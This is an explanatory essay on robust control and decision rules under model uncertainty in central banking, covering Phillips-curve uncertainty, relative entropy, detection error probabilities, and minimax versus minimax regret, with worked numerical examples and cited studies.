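# Robust control in central banking and what it teaches about deciding under model doubt

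## What a central bank decides, and how its model can fail

Robust control is a family of methods, taken from engineering, for finding policies that limit the worst loss over a set of models. In the late 1990s economists began to apply it to monetary policy, the setting of interest rates by central banks. Central banks were a natural place to try it because they act on forecasts from models that their own staff know to be partly wrong, and they cannot wait for better models before deciding.

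### The interest rate decision

A central bank's main decision is its policy rate, the short-term interest rate it sets. At the US Federal Reserve this is the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. Bernanke (2007), in *Monetary Policy under Uncertainty*, described this overnight rate as the main operating target of most central banks. A higher policy rate raises longer-term interest rates and lowers share prices. Households and firms then spend less, and after a while prices rise more slowly. Many central banks aim at a published inflation target. The Federal Reserve's is 2 per cent a year. In April 2024 its vice chair put inflation over the previous twelve months at about 2.7 per cent (Jefferson 2024, *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*).

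Between the policy rate and inflation stands the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it can produce without pushing inflation up. An economy producing 1 per cent less than that has an output gap of −1. The Phillips curve is the relation between this gap and inflation. Rustem, Wieland and Zakovic (2005), in *Stochastic Optimization and Worst-Case Analysis in Monetary Policy Design*, work with a very simple version, which earlier researchers had estimated on annual euro-area data from 1976 to 1998:

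next year's inflation = this year's inflation + 0.34 × next year's output gap + a random shock

In the same model, a real interest rate (the policy rate minus inflation) one point above its normal level lowers next year's output gap by 0.40 points.

To compare outcomes, economists give the bank a loss function, a formula that scores outcomes by how far they miss the targets, so that lower is better. The usual one is quadratic, meaning that it squares the misses:

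loss = ω × (inflation − target)² + (1 − ω) × (output gap)²

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the bank cares about inflation relative to output. Because misses are squared, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss, and a miss below target counts as much as an equal miss above it.

Suppose that inflation is 4 per cent, the target is 2, the output gap is zero and ω is one half. If the bank keeps the real rate at its normal level and no shock arrives, next year's loss is ½ × 2² = 2. If it holds the real rate 1.5 points above normal, the output gap falls to −0.6, inflation comes down to about 3.8 per cent, and the loss is about 1.8. To bring inflation all the way back to target within the year, the bank would need an output gap of about −5.9 and a real rate nearly 15 points above normal, for a loss of about 17. So it tightens, but gradually. (A real calculation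 adds up losses over many future years, which justifies doing somewhat more in the first year than this one-year sum suggests.)

The annual model does not show how slowly all this happens. *Robust Monetary Policy under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) uses a quarterly model of the American economy in which a change in the policy rate first affects output a quarter later, and inflation a quarter after that. If the policy rate is held one point higher for a year, working the equations forward gives an output gap about 0.27 points lower at the end of that year, but inflation only about 0.03 points lower. After two years, inflation is about 0.15 points lower. Milton Friedman called these delays "long and variable lags". Because a bank that waits to see inflation before acting will act late, central banks have to rely on forecasts, and therefore on models.

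### How the model can be wrong

The model's parameters are uncertain. The estimated slope of the euro-area Phillips curve, 0.34, has a standard error of 0.13, so a range of two standard errors either way runs from 0.08 to 0.60. Removing the two points of excess inflation means losing a total of about 5.9 per cent of a year's output at the central estimate, 3.3 per cent at the top of the range and 25 per cent at the bottom. The true slope may also change over time. Econometricians have found that American inflation has become much less responsive to unemployment in recent decades, and Jefferson mentions one explanation, that central banks controlled inflation so well that the data no longer reveal the slope.

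A bank can also misjudge how long a shock will last. A jump in energy prices raises inflation whatever the bank does. Because policy acts with a lag, the right response depends on whether the effect will still be there in a year or two. In *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty*, Kohn (2006), then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, contrasted two policymakers facing a run of such shocks. One believes that the public trusts the bank to stabilise prices, so inflation falls back quickly with little loss of output or jobs. The other suspects that people extrapolate from recent inflation, in which case the shocks raise expected inflation and the bank needs a long period of slow growth and high unemployment to bring inflation down. They disagree about inflation persistence, the tendency of high or low inflation to continue once it has begun.

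Sometimes a model's structure is wrong because an equation is missing or has the wrong form. *Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States* (Tetlow and Ironside, 2005) examines 30 versions of FRB/US, the Federal Reserve staff's main model of some 300 equations, archived between July 1996 and November 2003. The early versions gave the economy's productive potential a fixed trend, so they treated nearly every surprise in output as a change in demand. Then the economy began to grow faster than forecast. The July 1996 forecast was for growth of 2.2 per cent over the next four quarters, but the economy grew by 4.0 per cent, and inflation was lower than forecast. The staff rewrote the model so that surprises of this kind could raise estimated potential. In the 1996 version, potential business output grew at about 2 per cent a year. By January 2001 the estimate for some dates was above 5 per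 cent, and later versions reversed much of that increase. The August 2000 forecast was for growth of 4.5 per cent, but the economy grew by 0.8 per cent. The forecasts missed by this much even though competent economists were revising the model as evidence came in.

The data are unreliable too. Kohn gave an example from the week of the speech. One official measure had shown hourly pay rising by almost 7 per cent over the past year, until new figures cut that to 4.5 per cent, while a separate index put the rise at 3 per cent. Tetlow and Ironside nevertheless doubt that revisions to published statistics are a major problem for policy. The larger errors are in quantities that nobody observes, especially potential output, and these are as much products of the model as inputs to it. Bernanke cites work by Athanasios Orphanides showing how a mistaken view of the sustainable level of economic activity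 led to serious policy errors in the 1970s.

Finally, a relation that fits past data well can break once a central bank starts to exploit it, because people may change their behaviour in response to the policy. In the 1960s the dominant view was that a central bank could hold unemployment down indefinitely if it tolerated somewhat higher inflation. Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that workers and firms would come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, and that the gain in employment would then disappear.

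### Risk and ambiguity

A central bank can assign probabilities to some of these doubts but not to others. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, using "risk" for cases where the decision-maker knows the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where there are none to know. Uncertainty in which the decision-maker cannot assign definite probabilities is now usually called ambiguity. Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that the distinction makes no difference to a rational person, who will always act as if they had assigned personal probabilities.

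Daniel Ellsberg replied in 1961 with a thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black. A second holds 100 balls, red and black, in an undisclosed proportion. You win a prize if you draw the colour you name. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second, and the same is true for black. No set of probabilities fits both choices, because together they imply that red and black each have a chance below one half in the second urn, yet the two chances must add up to one. People who choose this way are avoiding bets whose probabilities they don't know.

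A central bank faces both risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. The standard error of 0.13 on the slope of the Phillips curve looks like risk, and the bank can average over the possible slopes. But that figure is meaningful only if the equation has the right form, and no standard error accounts for an equation that nobody has thought of. Kohn admitted to using the two terms loosely because policymakers seldom know enough about the probabilities to tell risk from uncertainty.

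Two rules for choosing a policy correspond to the two conditions. The first is to pick the policy with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss across models, weighted by each model's probability. A policy with a loss of 1 in a model with probability 0.8 and a loss of 6 in a rival model with probability 0.2 has an expected loss of 2, so it beats a policy with a loss of 4 in both. The second rule, minimax, is to pick the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. It requires no probabilities, and it reverses the ranking in this example because a worst loss of 4 is better than a worst loss of 6.

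### Where the idea came from

The minimax rule is older than its use in economics. The statistician Abraham Wald defended it in 1950 as a reasonable solution when probabilities over the possible states of the world do not exist or are unknown (quoted in Barlevy 2010, *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*). In 1967 Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer, who doubted that anyone had a well-confirmed theory of the whole economy, proposed a minimax strategy for choosing among indicators of monetary policy.

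Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, recount how economists of the 1970s built models in which everyone knows the true model of the economy. They borrowed the mathematics from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a goal, just as control engineers were discovering that policies designed for a supposedly correct model sometimes performed far worse than they should. From the mid-1970s, these engineers developed tools for designing policies that would work tolerably across a set of models close to the original. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, in *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, trace the robust control literature to a 1981 paper by George Zames.

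Decision theorists developed a similar idea from Ellsberg's urns. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out axioms for a person who holds a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and who judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Someone who thinks the second urn may hold anything from 40 to 60 red balls will value a bet on either colour as if its chance of winning were 40 per cent, and so will prefer the urn with known contents. Barlevy notes that researchers who followed Gilboa and Schmeidler study whether a dislike of ambiguity is logically consistent, whereas robust control is meant as advice on what to do about ambiguity.

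Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent combined these ideas from the late 1990s. They start with one reference model, which the decision-maker uses but does not fully trust, and consider distorted versions of it, using relative entropy to measure how far each version is from the original. They treat the choice of policy as a game in which the policymaker picks a policy to keep losses low and an imaginary opponent picks the most harmful distortion, subject to a penalty that rises with the size of the distortion.

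### What robustness means in practice

Robust policy at central banks can mean any of three things, and the evidence that banks have acted on each differs considerably.

The loosest form is informal insurance, in which a committee moves its rate further than its central forecast would justify because it fears one particular outcome. Kohn described the Federal Reserve's rate cuts of 2003 as partly insurance against deflation and found them reminiscent of robust control, but he did not suggest that the committee had computed a worst case. In *Robust Policy in Times of Pandemic*, Van den End and Ben-Haim see the features of a different strategy, robust satisficing, in European central banks' response to the pandemic. This strategy seeks an acceptable outcome over as wide a range of conditions as possible.

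A second meaning is the use of simple rules. Economists test each rule in several rival models and keep it if it does reasonably well in all of them. The best known is John Taylor's 1993 rule, which in its basic form raises the policy rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation above target and by half a point for each point of output gap. Jefferson says that policymakers have only ever used such rules as guides or benchmarks, and around 2000 Tetlow and von zur Muehlen knew of no central bank committed to a rule, apart from those that had fixed their exchange rate.

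In the strict sense, a bank uses robust control when it specifies a set of models, computes the minimax policy and sets its rate accordingly. There is no sign that any bank has done this, although the evidence is indirect. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found a robust rule almost identical to the one that best describes past American policy, but they did not think this was enough to show that the Federal Reserve had made its decisions robustly. Rustem and colleagues reported in 2005 that central bank staff routinely computed rules to minimise expected loss, while minimax was reputed to be too technical to apply. Twenty years later, in *Monetary policy decision-making and communication under high uncertainty*, Amaral, Ehlers and colleagues surveyed twelve central banks, including the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada. They found that these banks do not explicitly include uncertainty in how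 they link their rates to economic conditions. The banks instead allow for it through judgement, a preference for small steps, and scenarios, which are worked examples of how the economy might leave the forecast path.

Hinge (2026) reports in *Dark corners* that 89.4 per cent of 47 central banks use scenarios somewhere in making monetary policy. Don Coletti, an adviser to the governor of the Bank of Canada, told Hinge that probably the biggest technical challenge is combining several scenarios into one recommended path for the policy rate in a disciplined and transparent way. Expected loss and minimax are two ways to do this, and both need a list of models.

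## Choosing which models to guard against

A central bank that wants protection against a faulty model has to decide which faults to consider. If it considers too few, its policy can fail because of an ordinary fault it left out. If it considers every conceivable fault, the worst possible loss is unlimited under every policy, so the bank can't use worst losses to rank them. Economists have chosen which faults to include in three main ways, and the recommended interest rate depends heavily on which one they use.

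### Ranges, distances and lists

The simplest way is to name the doubtful parameters and give each one a range. A bank unsure of the slope of the euro-area Phillips curve could consider every slope from 0.08 to 0.60 and keep the rest of its model unchanged. Economists call this structured uncertainty because the bank has an idea where the error is, but not how large it is. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) instead considers doubt about inflation persistence in the euro area, and Jiao, Na and Singh (2026) consider doubt about the expectations of households and firms in Mexico between 1998 and 2007.

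Under unstructured uncertainty, the bank starts from its reference model and guards against every probability distribution within a certain distance of it, without specifying where the model is wrong. This set can cover a wrong coefficient, a missing variable or a shock that lasts longer than expected, even if the bank anticipated none of them. But the bank must decide how to measure distance and where to set the limit.

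A bank can also draw up a short list of rival models, each a complete account of the economy. Kohn's two policymakers, who disagree about inflation persistence, would give it a list of two. The models on a list can differ greatly. Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, treat small deviations from a reference model as one problem and vast disagreement about the true model as a separate, more ambitious one. A list's weakness is that it contains only models somebody has already written down.

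### Relative entropy and detection errors

The usual measure of distance is relative entropy. For a reference model q and a distorted model p, it is

relative entropy of p from q = the average, under p, of log [p(x) / q(x)]

To calculate the relative entropy of a model p with respect to the reference model q, one divides each possible observation's probability under p by its probability under q, takes the logarithm, and averages the results using p's probabilities. The average is zero if the models are identical, and it grows as they diverge. It is infinite if p gives some chance to an event that q rules out. So a bank that limits relative entropy can consider different odds for the events in its reference model, but it cannot add an event that the model treats as impossible.

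Suppose each quarter's forecast error x is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 0 under the reference model and 0.2 under the distorted model. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.2x − 0.02. Under the distorted model x averages 0.2, so the relative entropy is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 per observation. In general it is half the square of the shift, and over 100 independent observations it adds up to 2. Hansen and Sargent use the same formula, but they let the shift change from period to period and depend on the past, so a sequence of small shifts can represent missing lags or persistent shocks.

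To decide how much relative entropy to allow, they ask how easily a statistician could tell the two models apart. Suppose the statistician has 100 observations from one of the two models in the example. The best test is to pick the distorted model if the sample mean is above 0.1, halfway between 0 and 0.2. The sample mean has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the test is wrong only if the sample mean misses the true mean by more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction. For a normal variable, the probability of this is about 16 per cent, whichever model is true. The detection error probability is the average of the two error rates, so it is also about 16 per cent.

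With n observations and a shift of v, the statistician picks the wrong model with probability Φ(−v√n / 2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. For the shift of 0.2, that is 31 per cent of the time with 25 quarters of data, but only 2 per cent with 400. A bank with six years of data therefore has good reason to take this distorted model seriously, while a bank with a century of data could more or less dismiss it. Okubo, in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, shows how to compute exact error probabilities for a class of consumption models that also have independent normal errors.

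No formula determines how high the detection error probability should be. Hansen and Sargent applied the method to a small model of monetary policy by Laurence Ball. For one of the worst-case models they considered, a statistician with 147 observations would pick the wrong model a quarter of the time, and they thought it reasonable for a bank to guard against model errors of that size. In the independent-shock example, with 100 observations, the same cut-off would allow a constant shift of up to about 0.13, while a cut-off of 10 per cent would allow about 0.26. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) again presents detection error probabilities as a way to keep the amount of robustness empirically plausible. The method excludes many far-fetched models, but it measures only how hard two models are to tell apart. Two distorted models that are equally hard to detect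 can differ greatly in the harm they would do.

### How the set changes the policy

Onatski and Stock tested how much the choice of models matters. They used a two-equation quarterly model of the American economy, which Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson had estimated in 1999, and considered rules that set the policy rate from average inflation over the past four quarters and the current output gap. They looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss under each of several descriptions of the same bank's doubt, from the least structured to the most. The table shows how many points each rule raises the policy rate for one point of inflation and for one point of output gap.

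| What the bank guards against | Inflation | Output gap |
|---|---|---|
| No model error | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Any mix of shocks and model errors, scored by squared misses | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Any mix of shocks and model errors, scored by the largest miss | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Errors in all the model's relations, which may change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Changing errors only in how interest rates affect output and output affects inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

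For the last two rows, Onatski and Stock used the largest errors under which any such rule could keep the economy stable. When they assumed that the errors were fixed over time, the response to inflation fell below the no-error figure and towards 1, while the response to the output gap hardly changed. Doubt about the same model can therefore more than double the response to inflation or reduce it, depending on the errors assumed. Noisy data, which normally justify a gentler response, made little difference to the most aggressive rule. With moderate noise, its response to inflation stayed between 5.84 and 6.23.

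Onatski and Stock had reservations about both ends of this range. If the bank guards against any mix of shocks and model errors, the worst case can consist entirely of shocks, so the resulting rule does not really address doubts about the model. They thought guarding only against fixed errors in a few coefficients was too narrow, since the model only approximates a more complicated economy that may be changing. They preferred to guard against time-varying errors in all the model's relations. Even that set has to be small, because once such errors can exceed about 0.8 of a standard error, no rule of this form is sure to keep the economy stable.

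Onatski and Williams found a more serious problem with unstructured uncertainty. Using the same two-equation model, they computed a rule for the extreme case, in which the bank fears errors of almost any size. The rule raised the policy rate by 3.10 points for each point of inflation and by 1.41 for each point of output gap, both with a delay. They then re-estimated the model with a few extra lags and checked how far its coefficients could move before the rule made the economy unstable. Instability appeared inside the 20 per cent confidence region, at values the data could not come close to rejecting. A version of Taylor's much milder rule kept the economy stable throughout the 60 per cent region.

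In the economy where the "extremely robust" rule failed, a rise in the real interest rate at first lowers output about five times as much as in the original model, but most of that effect reverses a quarter later. A bank that reacts strongly and late makes such an economy's swings larger. The unstructured set left out this danger because it represents model errors as extra shocks whose total size is limited, no matter how much the bank moves its interest rate. In reality, a mistake about the effect of interest rates matters more when the bank moves them more.

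Their remedy was to estimate the errors. They built a model of the reference model's mistakes, covering its coefficients and lags, the persistence of its shocks, and the faults in data available at the time of each decision. Without any prior beliefs, this produced a set so large that every rule they tried was unstable in its worst case. They therefore added the belief that most plausible economies would be stable under Taylor's rule. The minimax rule then had responses of 2.0 and 1.0, very close to the 2.1 and 1.2 that were best without any doubt. (These benchmarks are lower than Onatski and Stock's partly because the loss function penalises high or low interest rates instead of changes in them.)

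The most damaging errors in this set were low-frequency ones, which last longer than a business cycle. In the reference model, a lasting positive output gap makes inflation rise without limit, so even a small persistent error in that relation can do great harm. The bank guards against it by responding strongly. When Onatski and Williams allowed only errors with cycles of 6 to 32 quarters, the minimax rule's coefficients fell to 1.5 and 0.5, the same as in Taylor's rule, and the worst loss fell from 79.1 to 27.9. The coefficients of the rule with the lowest expected loss barely changed, from 2.73 and 1.18 to 2.64 and 1.08, because averaging already gave the slow errors less weight.

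Onatski and Williams concluded that the aggressive policies in earlier work probably came from too much emphasis on low-frequency uncertainty. They argued that the reference model wasn't designed to describe the long run, so its worst cases there deserve little attention. That criticism of the calculation seems right, but slow errors can still do harm. Misjudgements of the economy's sustainable level of activity did great damage in the 1970s, and a bank that leaves such errors out of the set it guards against needs some other protection from them. Later work has combined the focus on particular frequencies with a list of rival models. *Monetary policy rules model uncertainty meets design limits* looks across a large set of models for rules that reduce volatility at the frequencies policymakers most want to stabilise.

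### Aiming at the right part of the model

Knowing roughly where the model is wrong can matter more than being cautious in general. *Avoiding Nash Inflation* (Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, 2003) tests this in a simulated economy based on Thomas Sargent's account of American inflation in the 1970s. In this economy only surprise inflation lowers unemployment, and the public's expectations of inflation are right on average. The bank doesn't understand this. Each period it re-estimates the relation between inflation and unemployment, giving more weight to recent data, and acts on the result. When higher inflation seems to lower unemployment, the bank lets inflation rise gradually towards 5 per cent. Eventually, after a run of shocks, the bank concludes that the trade-off has gone and brings inflation down to around zero, and the cycle begins again.

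Tetlow and von zur Muehlen gave the bank different ways of allowing for its doubts. They ran each for 5,000 periods with the same shocks and discarded the first 1,000. The losses below are relative to those of a bank that treats its latest estimates as the truth.

| How the bank treats its doubts | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 1.00 |
| Treats the standard errors as ordinary risk | 1.07 |
| Unstructured uncertainty, weaker version | 1.64 |
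| Unstructured uncertainty, near the maximum | 2.52 |
| Coefficients within 0.2 standard errors | 1.10 |
| Coefficients within 0.25 standard errors | 0.79 |
| Coefficients within 2 standard errors | 0.90 |
| Coefficients within 3 standard errors | 0.97 |

A bank that could commit to zero inflation would have a loss of 0.77, so the best of these policies comes close to the ideal. Unstructured uncertainty made the outcome worse because the bank feared that unemployment would be higher than its model predicted and tried to prevent this with still more inflation. Treating the standard errors as risk did not help either, since the bank's mistake was not a sampling error. With a wide enough range for the coefficients, however, the bank guarded against the possibility that inflation does not reduce unemployment, which in this economy is true of any inflation the public expects. Inflation then averaged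 about zero, although it varied a good deal.

This supports structured uncertainty only if the bank can find the right coefficients to doubt. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen knew where the mistake was because they had specified the true economy. The result was also sensitive to the width of the range. With 0.2 standard errors, the bank did worse than if it had ignored its doubts, but with 0.25 it did much better. A real bank would have no simulation of the true economy in which to find that threshold.

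### When the feared event has never happened

Statistical tests are least helpful for the events that central banks may fear most. Suppose a bank has 100 quarters of data, with no collapse of public confidence in its inflation target. Its reference model puts the chance of a collapse at 1 in 1,000 each quarter, and a rival model puts it at 1 in 200. The probability of seeing no collapse in 100 quarters is then 90 per cent under the reference model and 61 per cent under the rival. A statistician who picks the rival only if the data include a collapse will be wrong 10 per cent of the time if the reference model is true and 61 per cent of the time if the rival is true. Averaging the two gives a detection error probability of about 35 per cent. The relative entropy is only 0.004 per quarter, a fifth of that for the shift in the mean, although the rival makes a collapse five times as likely.

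The record contains even less information about how bad a collapse would be. Suppose two models give a collapse the same probability, but output falls by 2 per cent in one and by 20 per cent in the other. Both give the same probability to everything the bank has observed, so no test on those observations can separate them. Yet a minimax policy will depend on whether the bank includes the more severe model in the set it guards against. The bank has to decide that by judgement, perhaps using theory or the experience of other countries.

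More data may not help, because a bank's own policy affects what it observes. Hansen and Sargent distinguish errors that are hard to detect in samples of ordinary size from errors that nobody could detect even with unlimited data. The second kind arises in a self-confirming equilibrium, where a government's model fits everything that happens under its current policy but is wrong about what would happen under a policy it never tries. A bank that has always raised rates promptly may have no evidence on what happens when it waits. Its critics' model fits the history no better than the bank's own, so they can only argue from theory or wait for what Hansen and Sargent call "unprecedented events".

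*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) extends this idea to people who suspect that all their models are wrong and who see only part of what others do. Their beliefs can survive indefinitely if the feedback from their own behaviour never contradicts them. Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of outcomes that can persist this way. This suggests that a central bank would benefit from looking for evidence outside its usual experience, but some of the models it fears will remain untested.

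### Doubting every model on the list

Recent theorists try to separate two kinds of doubt that older methods tended to mix. Formenti, following work by Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci, uses "ambiguity" narrowly, to mean not knowing which model in a set is right while assuming that one of them is. "Misspecification" is the further possibility that none of them is right. With Ellsberg's urn, the unknown number of red balls is a matter of ambiguity, since the true number must be between 0 and 100. A central bank can't be sure that its list of models includes the right one.

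Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a criterion that allows for both. The decision-maker begins with a set of "structured models", meaning models with a scientific or economic rationale. (This is a different use of the word from structured uncertainty, which concerns ranges for named parameters.) Around them lie "unstructured models", distributions with no rationale of their own, which serve only to represent ways in which the structured ones might be wrong. In terms of losses, the main version of the criterion gives each policy the score

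largest value, over all distributions p, of [expected loss under p − λ × relative entropy of p from the nearest structured model]

and picks the policy with the lowest score. The number λ expresses how much the bank trusts its list. If λ is infinite, the bank considers only the listed models and the criterion is ordinary minimax. If there is just one model on the list, the criterion reduces to Hansen and Sargent's earlier method, with its penalty on distortions of a single reference model. In between, the unstructured models act as what Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a "protective belt" around the list.

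The belt can change which policy a bank chooses. In a small example, policy A has expected losses of 3 and 4 in two listed models, and each unit of a standard normal shock adds 2 to its loss. Policy B has expected losses of 4 and 4.5, but each unit of the shock adds only 0.5. A bank that is sure one of the two models is right will choose A under minimax, because its worst expected loss is 4 instead of 4.5. For losses of this form, the belt adds to each policy's worst expected loss the square of its sensitivity to the shock, divided by 2λ. With λ equal to 1, A's score rises by 2 to 6 and B's rises by 0.125 to 4.625, so the bank chooses B. Although B has a higher expected loss in both listed models, its loss increases less if both are slightly wrong.

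The criterion gives a bank a sensible way to list specific fears, such as a collapse of confidence or unusually persistent inflation, while making a modest allowance for errors it cannot name. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* makes a related distinction between uncertainty about the prior probabilities of different statistical models and concern that the models themselves are misspecified. Neither approach determines which fears the bank should list, and choosing λ raises the same difficulties as choosing a detection error probability.

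A central bank could let its concern about missing models depend on how well its existing ones have explained past observations. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies a decision-maker who worries less when that fit is good. Their long-run behaviour can match expected loss, minimax or robust control, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes them dissatisfied. It can also move in cycles, and Lanzani applies the model to cycles in monetary policy. This approach is reasonable for errors that show up regularly in forecasts, but it is risky for rare events, because a long calm period would lead the bank to relax even if the danger had not changed.

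## Choosing a decision criterion

Once a central bank has a list of models, it can work out how much each policy would lose in each of them. It then needs a way to compare the policies, because usually none of them is best in every model. Suppose the bank has three models and three policies, with these invented losses:

| Policy | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 5 | 6 |
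| Middle | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Bold | 0 | 3 | 12 |

The bold policy does best in A and B, which the bank thinks more likely, and very badly in C. The cautious policy never does well, but its losses vary little.

### Three rules, three policies

If the bank gives the models probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bold policy has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1, the lowest of the three policies. Under minimax, the bank ignores the probabilities and chooses the cautious policy, whose loss is at most 6.

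A third rule, minimax regret, compares each policy's loss with the lowest loss available in the same model. The lowest losses are 0 in A, 3 in B and 6 in C. The cautious policy's losses exceed these by 4, 2 and 0, the middle policy's by 2, 1 and 2, and the bold policy's by 0, 0 and 6. The bank picks the policy whose largest excess is smallest, which is the middle one.

| Policy | Expected loss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
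|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Middle | 3.2 | 8 | **2** |
| Bold | **2.1** | 12 | 6 |

Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951 because he thought minimax too pessimistic. Regret here is not a feeling but the shortfall from the best result achievable under the true model. Savage called it "loss" in *The Foundations of Statistics* (2nd ed., 1972; first published 1954) and found the word "regret" too emotional, though the Reserve Bank of New Zealand later spoke of "least regrets".

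If the bank is willing to use probabilities, it will choose the same policy whether it averages losses or regrets. The average regrets here are 3.0, 1.7 and 0.6, each 1.5 below the corresponding expected loss, because the bank would lose 1.5 on average even if it always knew the right model. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) proves the same equivalence for policymakers with a quadratic loss function. So the choice between loss and regret matters only to a bank that won't commit to a single set of probabilities.

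### The beliefs a minimax choice implies

A bank that uses minimax states no beliefs about the models, but one can ask what beliefs would have led it to the same policy. Keep the probability of B at 0.3 and let c be the probability of C, which leaves 0.7 − c for A. The expected losses are

cautious: 4 × (0.7 − c) + 5 × 0.3 + 6c = 4.3 + 2c

middle: 2 × (0.7 − c) + 4 × 0.3 + 8c = 2.6 + 6c

bold: 0 × (0.7 − c) + 3 × 0.3 + 12c = 0.9 + 12c

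The bold policy is best until c reaches about 0.283, then the middle policy until c reaches 0.425, and after that the cautious one. So a bank that gives C one chance in ten and still adopts the cautious policy is acting as if C were more than four times as likely as it believes. However the remaining probability is divided between A and B, the cautious policy can be best only if C has a probability of at least one third, and the bold policy is always best if that probability is less than one fifth.

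Many sets of beliefs could justify the cautious policy, but theorists pay most attention to the least favourable prior. It comes from a game like Hansen and Sargent's, except that the bank's opponent picks the probabilities of the models. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, show that if this game has an equilibrium, the minimax policy has the lowest expected loss under the opponent's probabilities. The same is true of the minimax regret policy, although the opponent's probabilities then differ. In the example, an opponent maximising the bank's loss puts all the probability on C. One maximising its regret puts none on B, between a half and two thirds on A, and the rest on C.

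This mathematics is nearly as old as the minimax rule. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Abraham Wald was already using invented probabilities in 1939 to help prove theorems, but he refused to treat them as anyone's beliefs.

Some minimax choices don't minimise expected loss under any beliefs about the models. Suppose one policy loses 6 in both of two models, a second loses 0 and 10, and a third loses 10 and 0. The minimax choice is the first because its worst loss is smallest, but whatever the probabilities, either the second or the third has an expected loss of 5 or less. (Choosing between those two by coin toss would give an expected loss of 5 in either model, but central banks don't set interest rates that way.) Barlevy gives the example of a hiker lost in a forest exactly one mile from a straight road, in an unknown direction. The minimax path is certain to reach the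 road within about 6.4 miles, but no beliefs about the road's direction would make it the shortest path on average.

### Pessimism and the use of evidence

Savage objected to minimax mainly because it can make people ignore evidence. In his example, a man about to use a ladder wonders whether it is defective. If he throws it away, he loses 1. If he uses it, he loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. He can also run a free test that is wrong one time in a hundred. If he relies on the test and the ladder is defective, his expected loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09. That is more than the 1 he loses by throwing the ladder away, so under minimax he throws it away whatever the test result.

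The cautious central bank has the same problem. Suppose its staff can run a study that detects C 95 per cent of the time when C is true and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when it isn't. The bank could adopt the cautious policy if the study points to C and the bold one otherwise. Its expected losses would then be 0.2 in A, 3.1 in B and 6.3 in C, against 4, 5 and 6 if it is always cautious. Under minimax, the bank would still always be cautious, because 6 is less than 6.3. A study would not change its policy unless it could rule C out completely, just as no evidence can persuade someone who is already certain of C. Under minimax regret, the bank would use the study, since its largest regret would fall from 2 to 0.3.

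A defender of minimax can reply that its pessimism is deliberate. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls the rule "intentionally ultra-conservative". But intent hardly justifies giving up almost 4 points in A to save 0.3 in C. Savage's own remedy was to apply minimax to regret. Whether this always works is in dispute. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, constructed a case where minimax regret has the fault and ordinary minimax does not, and Sadler (2015) returned to the question in *Minimax and the value of information*.

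Herman Chernoff pointed out that under minimax regret, adding an option can change the bank's choice even if the bank doesn't take that option. If the first table also includes an emergency policy that loses 9 in A, 7 in B and 1 in C, the best possible loss in C falls to 1. The largest regret then rises to 5 for the cautious policy, 7 for the middle one and 11 for the bold one, and it is 9 for the emergency policy. The bank therefore switches from the middle policy to the cautious one. Savage compared this to a customer who buys a duck instead of a chicken after hearing that the butcher also has geese.

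He thought this showed that minimax regret cannot be said to find the best policy, but he still considered it a useful rule of thumb. The rule also looks less odd when a group decides. Savage reinterpreted it for people who agree on what they want but disagree about probabilities, such as a jury, and he thought it natural for a banquet committee to compromise on duck after learning about the goose. Committees make most interest-rate decisions. If three members each believe in a different model, the middle policy leaves the most dissatisfied member less dissatisfied than any other policy would.

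### The sure-thing principle

Savage's example of the sure-thing principle is a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without waiting to find out. Minimax can lead policymakers to violate this principle, and Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), saw no reason to recommend that they do so deliberately.

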